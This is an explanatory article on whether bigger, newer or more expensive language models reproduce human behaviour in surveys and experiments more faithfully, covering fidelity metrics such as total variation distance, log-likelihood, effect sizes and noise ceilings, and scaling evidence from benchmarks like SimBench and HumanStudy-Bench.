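# Does a larger or more expensive language model reproduce human behaviour better than smaller or open-weight models?

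## What does it mean for a language model to reproduce human behaviour?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since about 2022, social scientists have given these models the survey questions or experimental instructions that a person would receive, and analysed the replies as if people had given them. This practice, often called silicon sampling, has spread through opinion research, psychology, economics and marketing.

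How useful the replies are depends on fidelity, which is how closely a model's output matches measured human behaviour on the same task. Fidelity may not improve along with a model's other abilities, so the biggest, newest or most expensive model may not be the best at imitating people. Testing this requires defining "biggest" and deciding what counts as a match.

### How the models are made

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This random draw matters for simulation because the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, much as different people can answer the same question differently.

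A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine the probabilities. Developers set them in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. Pre-training runs the model over an immense quantity of text and produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a survey question, a base model may well answer it, but it may also write another question, because that is what comes next in a questionnaire. Post-training then adjusts the parameters using worked examples and rewards for outputs that people prefer or that a checker can verify. This produces the assistants that most people know from chat windows, and reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

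Some developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone can download, run and retrain these open-weight models. Proprietary models stay on their owners' computers, and researchers use them through a paid service.

### Five meanings of "bigger"

Someone who calls one model bigger or better than another may mean that it has more parameters, used more training compute, scores higher on general benchmarks, was released more recently or costs more. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests open-weight models with 4 billion to 753 billion parameters on a set of behavioural tasks. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. It grows with both the size of the model and the amount of training text, and a common rule of thumb puts it at six operations per parameter per token. General benchmarks are standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming.

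A developer's flagship model tends to be large, recent, expensive and at the top of the benchmark tables. Different benchmarks also agree fairly well on which models are better. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) summarised the scores of 35 models on more than a dozen tests with one number per model, which accounted for 62% of the variation.

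But size, training compute and capability don't always rise together, and a newer, more expensive model isn't necessarily larger. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla, from 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, Chinchilla took nearly twice as much compute to train, and it was the better model. Distillation, in which a small model trains on the outputs of a stronger one, further weakens the link between size and test scores. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have also come increasingly from post-training and inference-time compute (computation spent while answering, for example on written reasoning) rather than from size alone.

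A proprietary flagship and a small open-weight model differ in all five quantities and in post-training, so a difference in fidelity between them could come from any of these. For one part of their study, Ziems and colleagues avoided this problem by using 85 models that share an architecture and a training corpus but differ in training compute and in how it was split between parameters and tokens.

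### Playing a participant and forecasting a result

In the ultimatum game, a standard experiment in economics, one player (the proposer) receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another (the responder). If the responder accepts, both keep their shares; if not, both get nothing. Responders commonly reject offers they find unfair, even though accepting any positive offer would leave them with more money.

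A researcher can use a language model in this game in two different ways, the first of which is to have it play. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*, wrote a short scenario in which Mr. Wagner has $10, takes $6 for himself and offers Ms. Huang $4. The text stops just before Ms. Huang's decision, and the model supplies the next word, "accept" or "reject". They repeated this for every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10 and for 10,000 pairs of names, then plotted the share of acceptances against the size of the offer, as one would with human data. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) uses a newer version, in which the players divide 100 tokens described in the prompt as having real monetary value, and the model picks "Accept" or "Reject" from a list. In this use, the model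 is a role-played participant that answers as one person in each of many runs.

The other way is to ask the model for an outcome forecast. The researcher describes the rules and asks what percentage of responders will turn down $2 out of $10. The model replies with a number, without anyone playing the game.

The two draw on different things. A model that has absorbed a textbook chapter on the ultimatum game can forecast well from memory, whereas a role-played participant has to produce single decisions that add up to the right percentage. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, replayed twelve classic experiments trial by trial and found that models overwhelmingly recognised the studies and still failed to reproduce them. The gap can also run the other way. Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024), in *Automated Social Science*, had a model simulate social situations, such as an auction,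 and separately asked it how the simulations would turn out. It was good at naming the sign of an effect but unreliable on the magnitude, and its direct guesses of the auction's closing prices were inaccurate although the simulated auction closely followed auction theory. (The yardstick there was the simulation and economic theory, not a human sample.)

Published work sometimes combines forecasting with role-play. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) report forecasts of 469 experimental effects. They prompted GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond under each condition and used the difference between conditions as the prediction.

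Role-play requires a specification as well as a model. Liu and colleagues define a simulated participant as the combination of the two. The specification is everything the researcher adds to turn the model into a participant, such as an instruction to act as a person, an age and occupation, or a life story. Two teams that use the same model with different specifications therefore have, in effect, different participants.

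### Four levels of match

To reproduce human behaviour, a model playing the responder should at least accept generous offers more often than stingy ones. The smaller models that Aher and colleagues tested failed to do this, accepting fair and unfair offers at the same rate.

The next criterion is whether the model reproduces the size of the effect. Human responders rarely accept offers of 10% or less and nearly always accept half or more, so a model whose acceptance rate rose from 60% to 70% over that range would get the direction right but the size badly wrong. Direction seems to be much easier to reproduce than size. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) found that models reproduced several of the directional effects in a survey experiment on how accurate people judge information to be, but the magnitudes varied from model to model.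 In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) recovered the direction of human responses in three foreign-policy experiments, and they argue that such simulations can be informative even when they get the size wrong.

A researcher may also want a model to reproduce the whole distribution of answers. A model can match the average without matching the spread around it, and simulated participants often give much more similar answers than real people do, a failure called variance collapse. The researcher may even want to predict whether a particular person, with a particular history, would have accepted $2.

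Unless a model predicts every individual correctly, the aims of predicting individuals and reproducing the distribution of their behaviour can conflict. Suppose 70% of people accept a certain offer, and nothing known about them distinguishes those who accept from those who reject. A model that always answers "accept" is right about 70% of individuals, but its distribution contains no rejections. A model that answers "accept" at random 70% of the time reproduces the distribution, but it matches individuals' answers only 58% of the time on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

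*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that, in practice, rewording a prompt to match more individuals can worsen the fit to the overall distribution. The finding comes from 340 American respondents and two survey items. Huang and colleagues also found that performance at the individual level does not always align with performance at the distribution level. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) apply a stricter test in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*. They look at each simulated person's complete set of answers, because a sample can match the human distribution on every question and still consist of simulated people whose combinations of opinions no real person holds.

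### Where the practice came from

Aher and colleagues first circulated their work in 2022 and called their method a Turing Experiment, after Alan Turing's imitation game. It tests whether a model can stand in for a representative sample of participants in a specific study, whereas Turing's game tests whether a machine can pass for one person. They simulated the ultimatum game, people reading confusing sentences, Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, and people guessing general-knowledge quantities. They ordered OpenAI's models, now obsolete, by price and expected the more expensive ones to reproduce human behaviour more faithfully. This held in three of the four experiments, but in the guessing task the later models' answers were more accurate than people's.

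In 2023, the economist John Horton proposed a related idea. Economists have long reasoned about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary agent with stated preferences and resources. Horton suggested treating a language model as a *Homo silicus*, which researchers could give preferences and resources and then observe. The first draft of his paper used versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since retired. In the current version, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) call those first results woefully out of date and expect their new results to become outdated too.

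### Choosing a model for a study

The choice of model can change the finding, and a researcher who tests only one model would not see this. Horton and colleagues had several models play the same simple games about dividing money, without telling them what to value. Some chose the efficient split, while others tended to be selfish. In their test of status quo bias, the preference for whatever option is already in place, some models showed a strong bias and others barely any. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes an earlier test in which models given the same written specification responded significantly differently, and only one portrayed economists as less susceptible than laypeople to the way a question frames its options.

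The consequences of a wrong choice depend on how closely the study needs the model to match human behaviour. A researcher deciding which few of twenty candidate messages deserve a human trial needs the model to put their effects in roughly the right order, even if it gets the sizes wrong. A researcher using the simulation to decide how many people to recruit needs the sizes to be accurate too. The usual measure of effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between two group means divided by the spread of answers within the groups. A standard two-group experiment needs roughly 16/d² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, so a true d of 0.2 requires about 400 people per group. If the model exaggerates d to 0.4, the researcher will recruit only 100 per group and probably miss the effect. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with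 the human results but systematically overestimated effect sizes.

Cost also matters, though less than one might expect. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to generate 30 simulated counterparts for each of 2,012 survey respondents in Singapore. Asking the questions in small batches took 335 hours of computing time and cost about $604. Asking them all in a single prompt took 50 hours and cost about $302, and the cheaper samples were at least as faithful. For many projects, the larger worry is that a proprietary model can be withdrawn, as the early GPT-3 versions were, making exact replication impossible, whereas a downloaded open-weight model stays the same.

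### Two expectations

Ziems and colleagues ask whether continued scaling of language models will close the gap between simulated and real people, or whether the fidelity of a simulation is independent of the model's general capability and therefore needs its own research.

There is a decent argument that models which predict human writing better should also predict the people who wrote it better. A base model learns by predicting what people wrote, and people write at length about what they buy, resent, believe and refuse. Horton and colleagues add that the training text contains much, if not all, of published social science.

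The second expectation rests on developers' goals. They want correct answers and, as Ziems and colleagues point out, don't give social simulation priority in their training decisions. But a faithful simulated participant has to be wrong about as often as people are, and a group of them has to disagree about as much as people do. Post-training may make models less faithful, as the title of *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) states, and Liu and colleagues found no sign in their twelve experiments that larger models matched people better. If the first expectation is right, a researcher with a poor simulation can wait for the next flagship model, but if the second is right, waiting may achieve nothing and the money would be better spent on human data.

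## How is closeness to human results scored?

Whether a newer model imitates people better can depend on the measure. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared several open-weight models with participants in an experiment on affordable housing, one group of respondents at a time. Gemma 2 had the highest correlation with the human group averages (0.796, where 1 is perfect), so it was the best at predicting which groups would give higher answers than others. Phi had the smallest typical error, 0.384 against Gemma 2's 0.638. But Phi gave the same answer every time in at least half of the groups, which can't be seen from either figure.

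A researcher could pick either model as the winner and defend the choice, because the two measures reward different things.

### Distance between distributions

Suppose 60% of people choose option A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C, while a model's answers split 90/10/0. The total variation distance (TVD) adds up the gaps between the two sets of shares and halves the sum:

TVD(P,Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

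P stands for the human shares, Q for the model's, and the sum runs over the options. Here the distance is (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3, so 30% of the model's answers would have to change for the two distributions to match. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

A distance of 0.3 is hard to judge by itself, because on some questions a blind guess comes closer than that. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, a benchmark of 20 survey and behavioural datasets, therefore compare the model with a uniform distribution U, which gives every option the same share:

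S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P,Q) / TVD(P,U))

An exact match scores 100, and a model as far from the human answers as an even split scores 0. In the example, the even split is 0.267 away from the human answers, so S = 100 × (1 − 0.3/0.267) = −12.5. The model ranked the three options in the right order, but it was so overconfident that an even split would have been closer.

S is undefined when people split evenly, because TVD(P,U) is then zero, so for the published scores Hu and colleagues divide by the average baseline distance for the whole dataset instead. This hardly affects a dataset's average score, which still compares the model's average distance with the uniform guess's, but it can change the score for a single question a lot. With a baseline of 0.335, the average for the part of SimBench that covers broad populations, the model in the example would score about +10.

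TVD ignores the order of the options. On a five-point scale, moving 20% of the answers from "agree" to "strongly agree" gives a TVD of 0.2, and so does moving them to "strongly disagree". The Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, multiplies the share of answers moved by the number of steps, so it is 0.2 for the first error and 0.6 for the second. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is another alternative, but it becomes infinite if a model gives no probability to an option that somebody chose, as in the example above. Hu and colleagues preferred TVD partly for this reason.

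The choice among these distances seems to matter little. Across eight models, Hu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between TVD and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded relative of KL. A few models with nearly equal scores changed order. For example, GPT-4.1 was slightly closer to people than DeepSeek-R1 on TVD (0.209 against 0.211) but slightly further away on Jensen–Shannon (0.070 against 0.069). *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) also found the same trends whether it used TVD, KL, Jensen–Shannon or earth mover's distance.

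How researchers obtain the model's distribution matters more. For base models, Hu and colleagues used the probability of each answer option as the next token. They asked assistants to state the percentage of a group that would choose each option, because this gave better scores for every assistant they checked than token probabilities, which often scored far below zero. A stated percentage is an outcome forecast, so an assistant's high SimBench score doesn't show that it would do as well when role-playing a participant.

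### Likelihood of individual choices

Distances between distributions take no account of who gave which answer. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) does, because it uses the probability that the model gave to each person's actual choice:

NLL = −(1/n) Σ ln p(yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the i-th choice and n is the number of choices. Lower values are better, and a model that gave probability 1 to every choice people made would score 0.

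In the earlier ultimatum-game example, 70% of people accept the offer. A model that gives "accept" a probability of 0.7 has an average NLL of 0.61, and one that gives both answers 0.5 has 0.69. A model that gives "accept" 0.99 has 1.39, about twice as bad as the 0.5 model, because it gives the answer chosen by the other 30% a probability of only 0.01. If each model were scored only on its most likely answer, the 0.7 and 0.99 models would both be right 70% of the time.

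*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* applies NLL to Psych-201, a collection of experiment transcripts from 208,021 participants. The best model averaged 1.557. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the model typically assigned a probability of about 21% to what people did. Whether that is good depends on how many options people had and how predictable they are. In the ultimatum example, no model can average below 0.61 unless it has information that distinguishes the people who accept from those who refuse.

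NLL penalizes overconfidence heavily, so a poor score might only mean that a model is too sure of otherwise sensible predictions. To check this, the study also compared accuracy. Post-trained models were less accurate than their base models, which overconfidence alone would not explain.

NLL has two limits. Computing it requires the model's probabilities for specified answers, which many proprietary services don't provide. Also, the model predicts each choice after seeing the person's actual earlier choices, so a good NLL doesn't show that the model would keep making humanlike choices if it went through the experiment on its own.

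*Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which builds a "digital twin" of each survey respondent, points out that twins can be fairly accurate without capturing how individuals differ, by giving answers close to the average on every question. It therefore adds the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether the twins differ from one another in the right way. It also divides the standard deviation of the twins' answers by that of the human answers. A ratio well below 1 is a sign of variance collapse.

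### The size of an effect

Experimenters usually care less about the answers themselves than about how much a treatment changes them, so they compare values of Cohen's d:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

Here M₁ and M₂ are the group averages and SD is the standard deviation within the groups. To score a model, researchers take the absolute difference between the model's d and the human d for each effect, then average these differences across effects.

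If a persuasive message raises average support for a policy by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, d is 0.4. A model that matched both group averages exactly, but whose answers had a standard deviation of only 0.25, would give a d of 2.0. That is five times too large, an error of 1.6.

This makes the error in d good at detecting variance collapse, but mistakes can also cancel out. A model that halves both the difference and the spread still gets a d of 0.25/0.625 = 0.4, so its error is zero. Adding two points to everybody's answer also leaves d unchanged, so the error in d doesn't show whether a model has correctly predicted how popular the policy is. If all the simulated participants in both groups give identical answers, the spread is zero and d has no usable value. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo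 and colleagues, 2026) reports one comparison in which this happened to three recent flagship and general-purpose models.

Reporting averages and spreads separately avoids the cancelling. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports both, along with the Wasserstein distance, for experiments in operations management. The models often got the direction of an effect right, but their answers clustered on a few values, while human answers spread well beyond them.

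### Agreement on statistical significance

One simple way to score a simulation is to run the original study's statistical test on the model's answers and check whether the result is significant or not, as it was with the human data. Researchers call a result statistically significant when a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect (p < 0.05).

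Ye and colleagues did this for 53 tests, using a summary called F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

True positives (TP) are results significant in both the human data and the model's data. False positives (FP) are significant only in the model's data, and false negatives (FN) only in the human data. The formula doesn't include true negatives, where neither set shows a significant effect.

Chiron, the paper's own model, was trained on human data and had 20 true positives and 14 true negatives. Its other 19 verdicts were wrong, so its F1 was 40/(40 + 19) = 0.678. Four general-purpose models had 29 to 31 true positives but only 2 to 5 true negatives, and their F1 scores were between 0.741 and 0.785. Chiron therefore came last on F1, although it had the smallest average error in d (0.224, against 0.798 for the next best model).

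This happens because most published experiments report significant effects, so a model that finds an effect everywhere is usually right. Judging from the counts, at least 31 of the 53 human results were significant. Calling every result significant, without looking at the study, would therefore give an F1 of at least 0.738, which is higher than Chiron's. Variance collapse makes a model more likely to find effects everywhere, because a small difference is more likely to be significant when the answers vary less.

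The number of correct verdicts doesn't separate the models either. Chiron got 34 of the 53 right, and the other four got between 32 and 36. A fairer summary averages the success rate on real effects and the success rate on null results. Chiron scores higher than the other four on this average, calculated from the published counts.

Agreement on significance doesn't measure the size of an effect. It also depends on the number of participants, which researchers can set as high as they like in a simulation. With enough simulated people, almost any difference becomes significant. In HumanStudy-Bench, Liu and colleagues address this by giving each simulation the same sample size as the original study.

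### Probability of agreement

A fixed threshold also puts p = 0.049 and p = 0.051 in opposite camps although the evidence is almost the same. Liu and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a Probability Alignment Score (PAS). It starts from the Bayes factor Λ, which is how many times likelier the data would be if the effect existed than if it didn't. With even odds beforehand, the probability that the effect exists is π = Λ/(1 + Λ). The score for one test is the probability that the human data and the model's data support the same conclusion:

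A = π_h π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a)

The subscripts h and a stand for humans and agents (the simulated participants). If the human evidence is evenly balanced (π_h = 0.5), A is 0.5 for every model, so matching noise neither raises nor lowers a model's score.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others would make the same choice as them. The original study's test statistic was F = 49.1, which gives a Λ of about 100 million and a π_h of practically 1. They then suppose a model produces a weak F of 1.2, which gives a Λ of about 0.15, so π_a = 0.15/1.15 = 0.13 and A = 1 × 0.13 + 0 × 0.87 = 0.13.

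The paper prints about 0.20 instead. The three-way version of the formula used in its software can't explain the difference. That version multiplies the human and model probabilities for each outcome (a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect) and adds the products. Nearly all of the human probability is on the positive effect, so the three-way score equals the model's probability of a positive effect, which is at most 0.13. A score of 0.20 would require a Λ of 0.25. The printed number is probably a mistake, but a harmless one, because both values indicate disagreement and the benchmark's results don't depend on the illustration.

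To turn scores for single tests into a benchmark score, Liu and colleagues combine the tests behind each finding on a transformed scale that gives more weight to extreme values. For example, scores of 0.99 and 0.50 combine to 0.91, while their ordinary average is 0.745. Every study counts equally in the final score.

PAS has no sharp cutoff at p = 0.05, but it still has the problem of one-sided evidence. Liu and colleagues chose classic effects that have held up in replications, so π_h is close to 1 for nearly every test and A is close to π_a. On these studies, PAS mostly measures how strongly the model's data support the expected effect, so a model that exaggerated every effect in the right direction would score very well.

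This measure also ignores how much answers vary. Liu and colleagues defend this, arguing that some of the variation among people has nothing to do with the hypothesis, and that scoring the distance between distributions would require models to reproduce it. Their argument is reasonable for testing whether a theory's predicted effect appears, but it would make little sense for opinion polling, where the distribution of answers is the result.

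### Consistency of effect sizes

Since PAS takes no account of magnitude, HumanStudy-Bench has a second measure, the Effect Consistency Score (ECS). It converts the results of different tests to Cohen's d. A correlation r, for instance, becomes d = 2r/√(1 − r²). It then compares the list of human effects with the list of simulated ones:

ECS = ρ × C_b, where C_b = 2σ_a σ_h / (σ_a² + σ_h² + (μ_a − μ_h)²)

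The first factor, ρ, is the ordinary correlation between the two lists, and it is high when the effects that are large in people are also large in the simulation. The second, C_b, measures calibration. It equals 1 when the two lists have the same mean μ and the same standard deviation σ, and falls as they drift apart. (These are means and standard deviations of effects, not of people's answers.)

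Suppose three human effects are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A model that makes each effect ten times larger has a perfect ρ of 1, but its C_b and ECS are both only 0.03. A model that swaps the first two effects, producing 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, has a perfect C_b of 1, but its ρ and ECS are both 0.5. ECS alone doesn't show whether the error is in the pattern or the size of the effects, so ρ and C_b are worth reporting separately. In HumanStudy-Bench, the pattern was the bigger problem, since no combination of model and specification had a ρ above 0.31, while some had a C_b near 1.

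Putting such different experiments on one scale might distort the pattern. Liu and colleagues tested this by recalculating ECS separately for each type of statistical test, so that no conversion between types was needed. The values stayed between 0.11 and 0.16.

ECS has the same weaknesses as Cohen's d, including that errors in the difference between means and in the spread can cancel out. It also doesn't account for whether an effect is statistically significant. Gemini 3 Flash with demographic details had the best PAS, while Claude Haiku 4.5 with only an instruction to act as a participant had the best ECS.

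### The noise ceiling

The best ECS in HumanStudy-Bench was 0.265. How bad this is depends on the noise ceiling, which is the best score any predictor could reach given the randomness in the human data. The ceiling is below 1 because a second group of people wouldn't exactly reproduce the first group's results.

Liu and colleagues used simulation to estimate the ECS that a second human study would reach. They took the 43 findings for which they could recover a Cohen's d and treated each published value as the true effect. Chance alone makes repeated studies of n people vary around that value with a standard error of roughly √(4/n + d²/(2n)). For 100 people and a d of 0.5, this is about 0.2, so repeat studies would commonly find values from 0.3 to 0.7. They simulated two replications of every finding with this variation, calculated the ECS between the two sets, and repeated this 1,000 times.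 The average was 0.928, and the best model configuration reached about 29% of that. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) builds a human reference level in much the same way, by simulating replications of each test at its original sample size.

The score of 0.928 is for a rerun with its own sampling noise. A model that knew the true effects would have noise on only one side of the comparison and could do slightly better, with a ρ of about 0.965 instead of 0.932 by the standard formula for reliability. But the simulation assumes that the published effects are exactly right and that studies differ only by chance. Real replications also differ in their participants, place and decade, so they would probably agree less well than the simulated reruns.

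When the score is a distance, lower is better, and the distance between human samples sets the floor. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* measured this floor and found an average total variation distance (TVD) of 0.098 between human samples, compared with 0.561 between people and the model Qwen. Qwen's distance was larger than the human one in all 18 groups compared, so sampling noise can't explain the gap.

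Even a perfect prediction gets a higher TVD on average when the human sample is small. Two of SimBench's datasets include questions answered by as few as ten people. If a population is evenly split between two options, a sample of ten will miss the even split by 12 percentage points on average, so a model that correctly predicted 50/50 would get an average TVD of 0.12. By comparison, the best model's average TVD across the benchmark was 0.191. With 300 respondents, the minimum for most of SimBench's large surveys, the same 50/50 prediction would get an average TVD of about 0.02.

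## Does fidelity rise with model size and training compute?

On average, fidelity rises with model size and training compute. Hu and colleagues found that the larger models in most families came closer to human answers, and Ziems and colleagues found that error on three kinds of social-science task fell steadily as training compute grew. But each further gain takes more compute than the last, and fidelity improves little for some tasks and populations.

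### The size trend in SimBench

Each SimBench test case pairs a multiple-choice question with the answers a group of people gave. The 20 datasets include opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, choices between gambles, moral dilemmas, general-knowledge questions and ratings of jokes, with participants from more than 130 countries. The model is told in the prompt that it is a group of people with something in common, such as living in the United States and working on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Slightly more than half of the 13,510 test cases cover a dataset's whole population, and the rest cover narrower groups that share one characteristic, such as an age band or a religion.

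Hu and colleagues tested 45 models. The best, Anthropic's proprietary Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80 on a scale where 0 is as good as guessing an even split and 100 is an exact match. Thirty-four models scored below 20, and ten of those, all with 13 billion parameters or fewer, scored below zero. All 45 date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't cover the flagship models of late 2026.

The families that come in several sizes give a better idea of what size contributes:

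| Model | Parameters (billions) | Base model's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 8.8 | −12.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 | not tested | 28.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 7.7 | 18.6 |
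| Gemma 3 | 27 | 5.5 | 18.3 |
| OLMo 2 | 7 | 2.6 | −21.4 |
| OLMo 2 | 13 | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| OLMo 2 | 32 | 15.9 | 18.3 |

Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the number of parameters adds about the same number of points. The Llama assistants fit this description well, gaining 5.3 points per doubling between 8 and 70 billion parameters and 4.7 between 70 and 405 billion. At the lower rate, a Llama assistant would need about 10 trillion parameters to score 50. The Qwen assistants gained 14 points when they doubled from 7 to 14 billion parameters, but only about 3 per doubling after that.

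Exceptions include Gemma's 27-billion-parameter assistant, which did no better than the 12-billion one, and the 70-billion Llama base model, which scored below the 8-billion one. The Llama result might be an artefact of rounding. Hu and colleagues stored the 70-billion base model's parameters in 4 bits each, instead of the 8 bits they used for smaller base models, which can make a model slightly worse. When they tested 4-bit storage on the small Llama assistant, its average distance from human answers rose from 0.262 to 0.272. That increase of 0.010 is larger than the 0.004 gap between the two Llama base models.

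The assistants gained much more from size than the base models did. From 14 to 72 billion parameters, Qwen's assistants improved by 6.9 points and its base models by 1.4. Some of this difference may arise because assistants were scored on the percentages they stated and base models on their token probabilities. The assistants' gain was also in forecasting and may not carry over to role-play.

Memorisation could also produce a size trend, since larger models memorise more of their training text, which may include some of the survey results. Hu and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter much. Archives distribute most of the data as files for statistical software, which a model can't easily learn from. Even the best models score only about 60 on OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions that is among the most likely to appear in training data. Hu and colleagues also cite the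 consistent improvement with size as a sign of real ability, but this argument is weaker because memorisation would increase with size too.

An average over 20 datasets also hides large differences between tasks. The leading models did best on ordinary opinion surveys and worse on gambles and moral dilemmas. Even these models often did worse than an even split across the answer options on a questionnaire about Machiavellian attitudes, a set of conspiracy beliefs and the joke ratings.

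### Which general abilities go with fidelity?

Size is only a rough guide to a model's capability, so Hu and colleagues also compared SimBench scores with results on five general benchmarks. The correlation was 0.94 for MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects, and 0.86 for GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. It was 0.79 for an instruction-following test, 0.71 for users' ratings of chatbots and 0.48 for AIME, a mathematics competition. They conclude that simulating people depends more on broad, knowledge-heavy reasoning than on specialised skill.

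These correlations rest on only eight models. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro and from about −0.3 to 0.9 for AIME. The link with broad knowledge is therefore fairly secure, but the sample is too small to establish that mathematical ability matters less.

Ziems and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger set of 35 base models. Fidelity to Canadian survey answers correlated most strongly with scores on two tests of common sense, Winograd (an absolute correlation of 0.78) and HellaSwag (0.73), and much less strongly with programming (0.38). In one experiment on learning from rewards, fidelity correlated most strongly with MMLU (0.80), the older version of MMLU-Pro. If this pattern holds more widely, a new model that is mainly better at programming may be only slightly better at imitating people.

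### A controlled test of training compute

Ziems and colleagues began with a controlled suite of models that share an architecture and training text, because models in the same family can differ in more than size.

A compute scaling law describes how a model's loss, meaning its error on some task, falls as training compute grows. The paper gives the usual form, a power law:

log L = α + β log C, which is the same as L = A × C^β

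L is the loss, C is the training compute, and β is a negative number that sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. If β is −0.1, ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79, and the next tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.79 again. Each equal relative reduction in loss therefore takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

To estimate such a law, researchers have to decide how to split each compute budget between model size and training text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a budget of 10^20 FLOPs can train a model with 1 billion parameters on about 17 billion tokens, or one with 4 billion parameters on about 4 billion tokens. A model that is too big for its budget is trained on too little text, and one that is too small can't benefit fully from its training text. In the IsoFLOP method ("iso" means equal), researchers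 train several models on the same budget, each with a different split, and keep the best. They repeat this for other budgets and fit a line through the best points, so that a poor choice of model size at one budget doesn't distort the trend.

Ziems and colleagues used a suite of 85 models with 0.2 to 12 billion parameters and training compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. All have the architecture of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, and were trained on DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages.

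The models were tested on three tasks, one of which uses the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. The model is given a partly completed questionnaire, which might show that the respondent is a millennial woman in rural Bangladesh with a primary education, and has to predict how people like her answer the next question. The loss is the KL divergence between the distribution of survey answers and the model's probabilities.

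The second task uses Psych-101, an earlier, smaller version of the Psych-201 collection of experiment transcripts. The loss is again the negative log-likelihood of each participant's next choice. The third task uses Americans' Changing Lives, a study that interviewed the same people six times between 1986 and 2019. The model predicts a person's answer in 2019 from the earlier interviews.

Loss fell as training compute rose on all three datasets, with compute accounting for 97% of the variation in loss on Psych-101, 88% on the long-running American study and 85% on the World Values Survey. Nobody had trained these models to imitate survey respondents or experimental participants, so they must have picked up the ability from ordinary web text. This is the best evidence that getting better at predicting human writing makes a model better at predicting people.

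A high r² shows only that the points lie close to the line. The line can still be shallow, and a model can improve steadily while remaining far from human behaviour. Each line is also fitted to just one point per compute budget, which is far fewer than 85 points. The models are tiny by commercial standards, too. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3,000 times as much compute as the largest budget.

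### What lower loss is worth

Researchers who want to use a simulation need to know how often it will be right, but the small models in the controlled suite were too weak to show this. Ziems and colleagues therefore tested 35 existing base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, from families such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. They avoided assistant models because post-training tends to reduce the variety of a model's answers.

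They used these models to fit observational scaling laws, which relate fidelity to a model's general benchmark score instead of its training compute and so allow comparisons between model families. They also used them to fit curves that convert loss into accuracy, and combined these curves with the compute scaling laws to estimate how much compute a given improvement would take.

For one experiment, in which people learn which options pay best, the most accurate model was Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. It predicted 72% of choices, with a loss of 0.7. Reaching 90% would require a loss of about 0.2, which Ziems and colleagues estimate would take 40 times more compute.

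More compute is expected to help much less on the long-running American study. The best model, Yi 1.5 with 34 billion parameters, got 65% of the 2019 answers right, and gaining another five percentage points is estimated to take more than 1,000 times as much compute. By the rule of thumb, training Yi on 3.6 trillion tokens had already taken about 7,000 times the largest compute budget in the controlled suite. The estimate therefore extends a line fitted to small models to more than 7 million times that budget.

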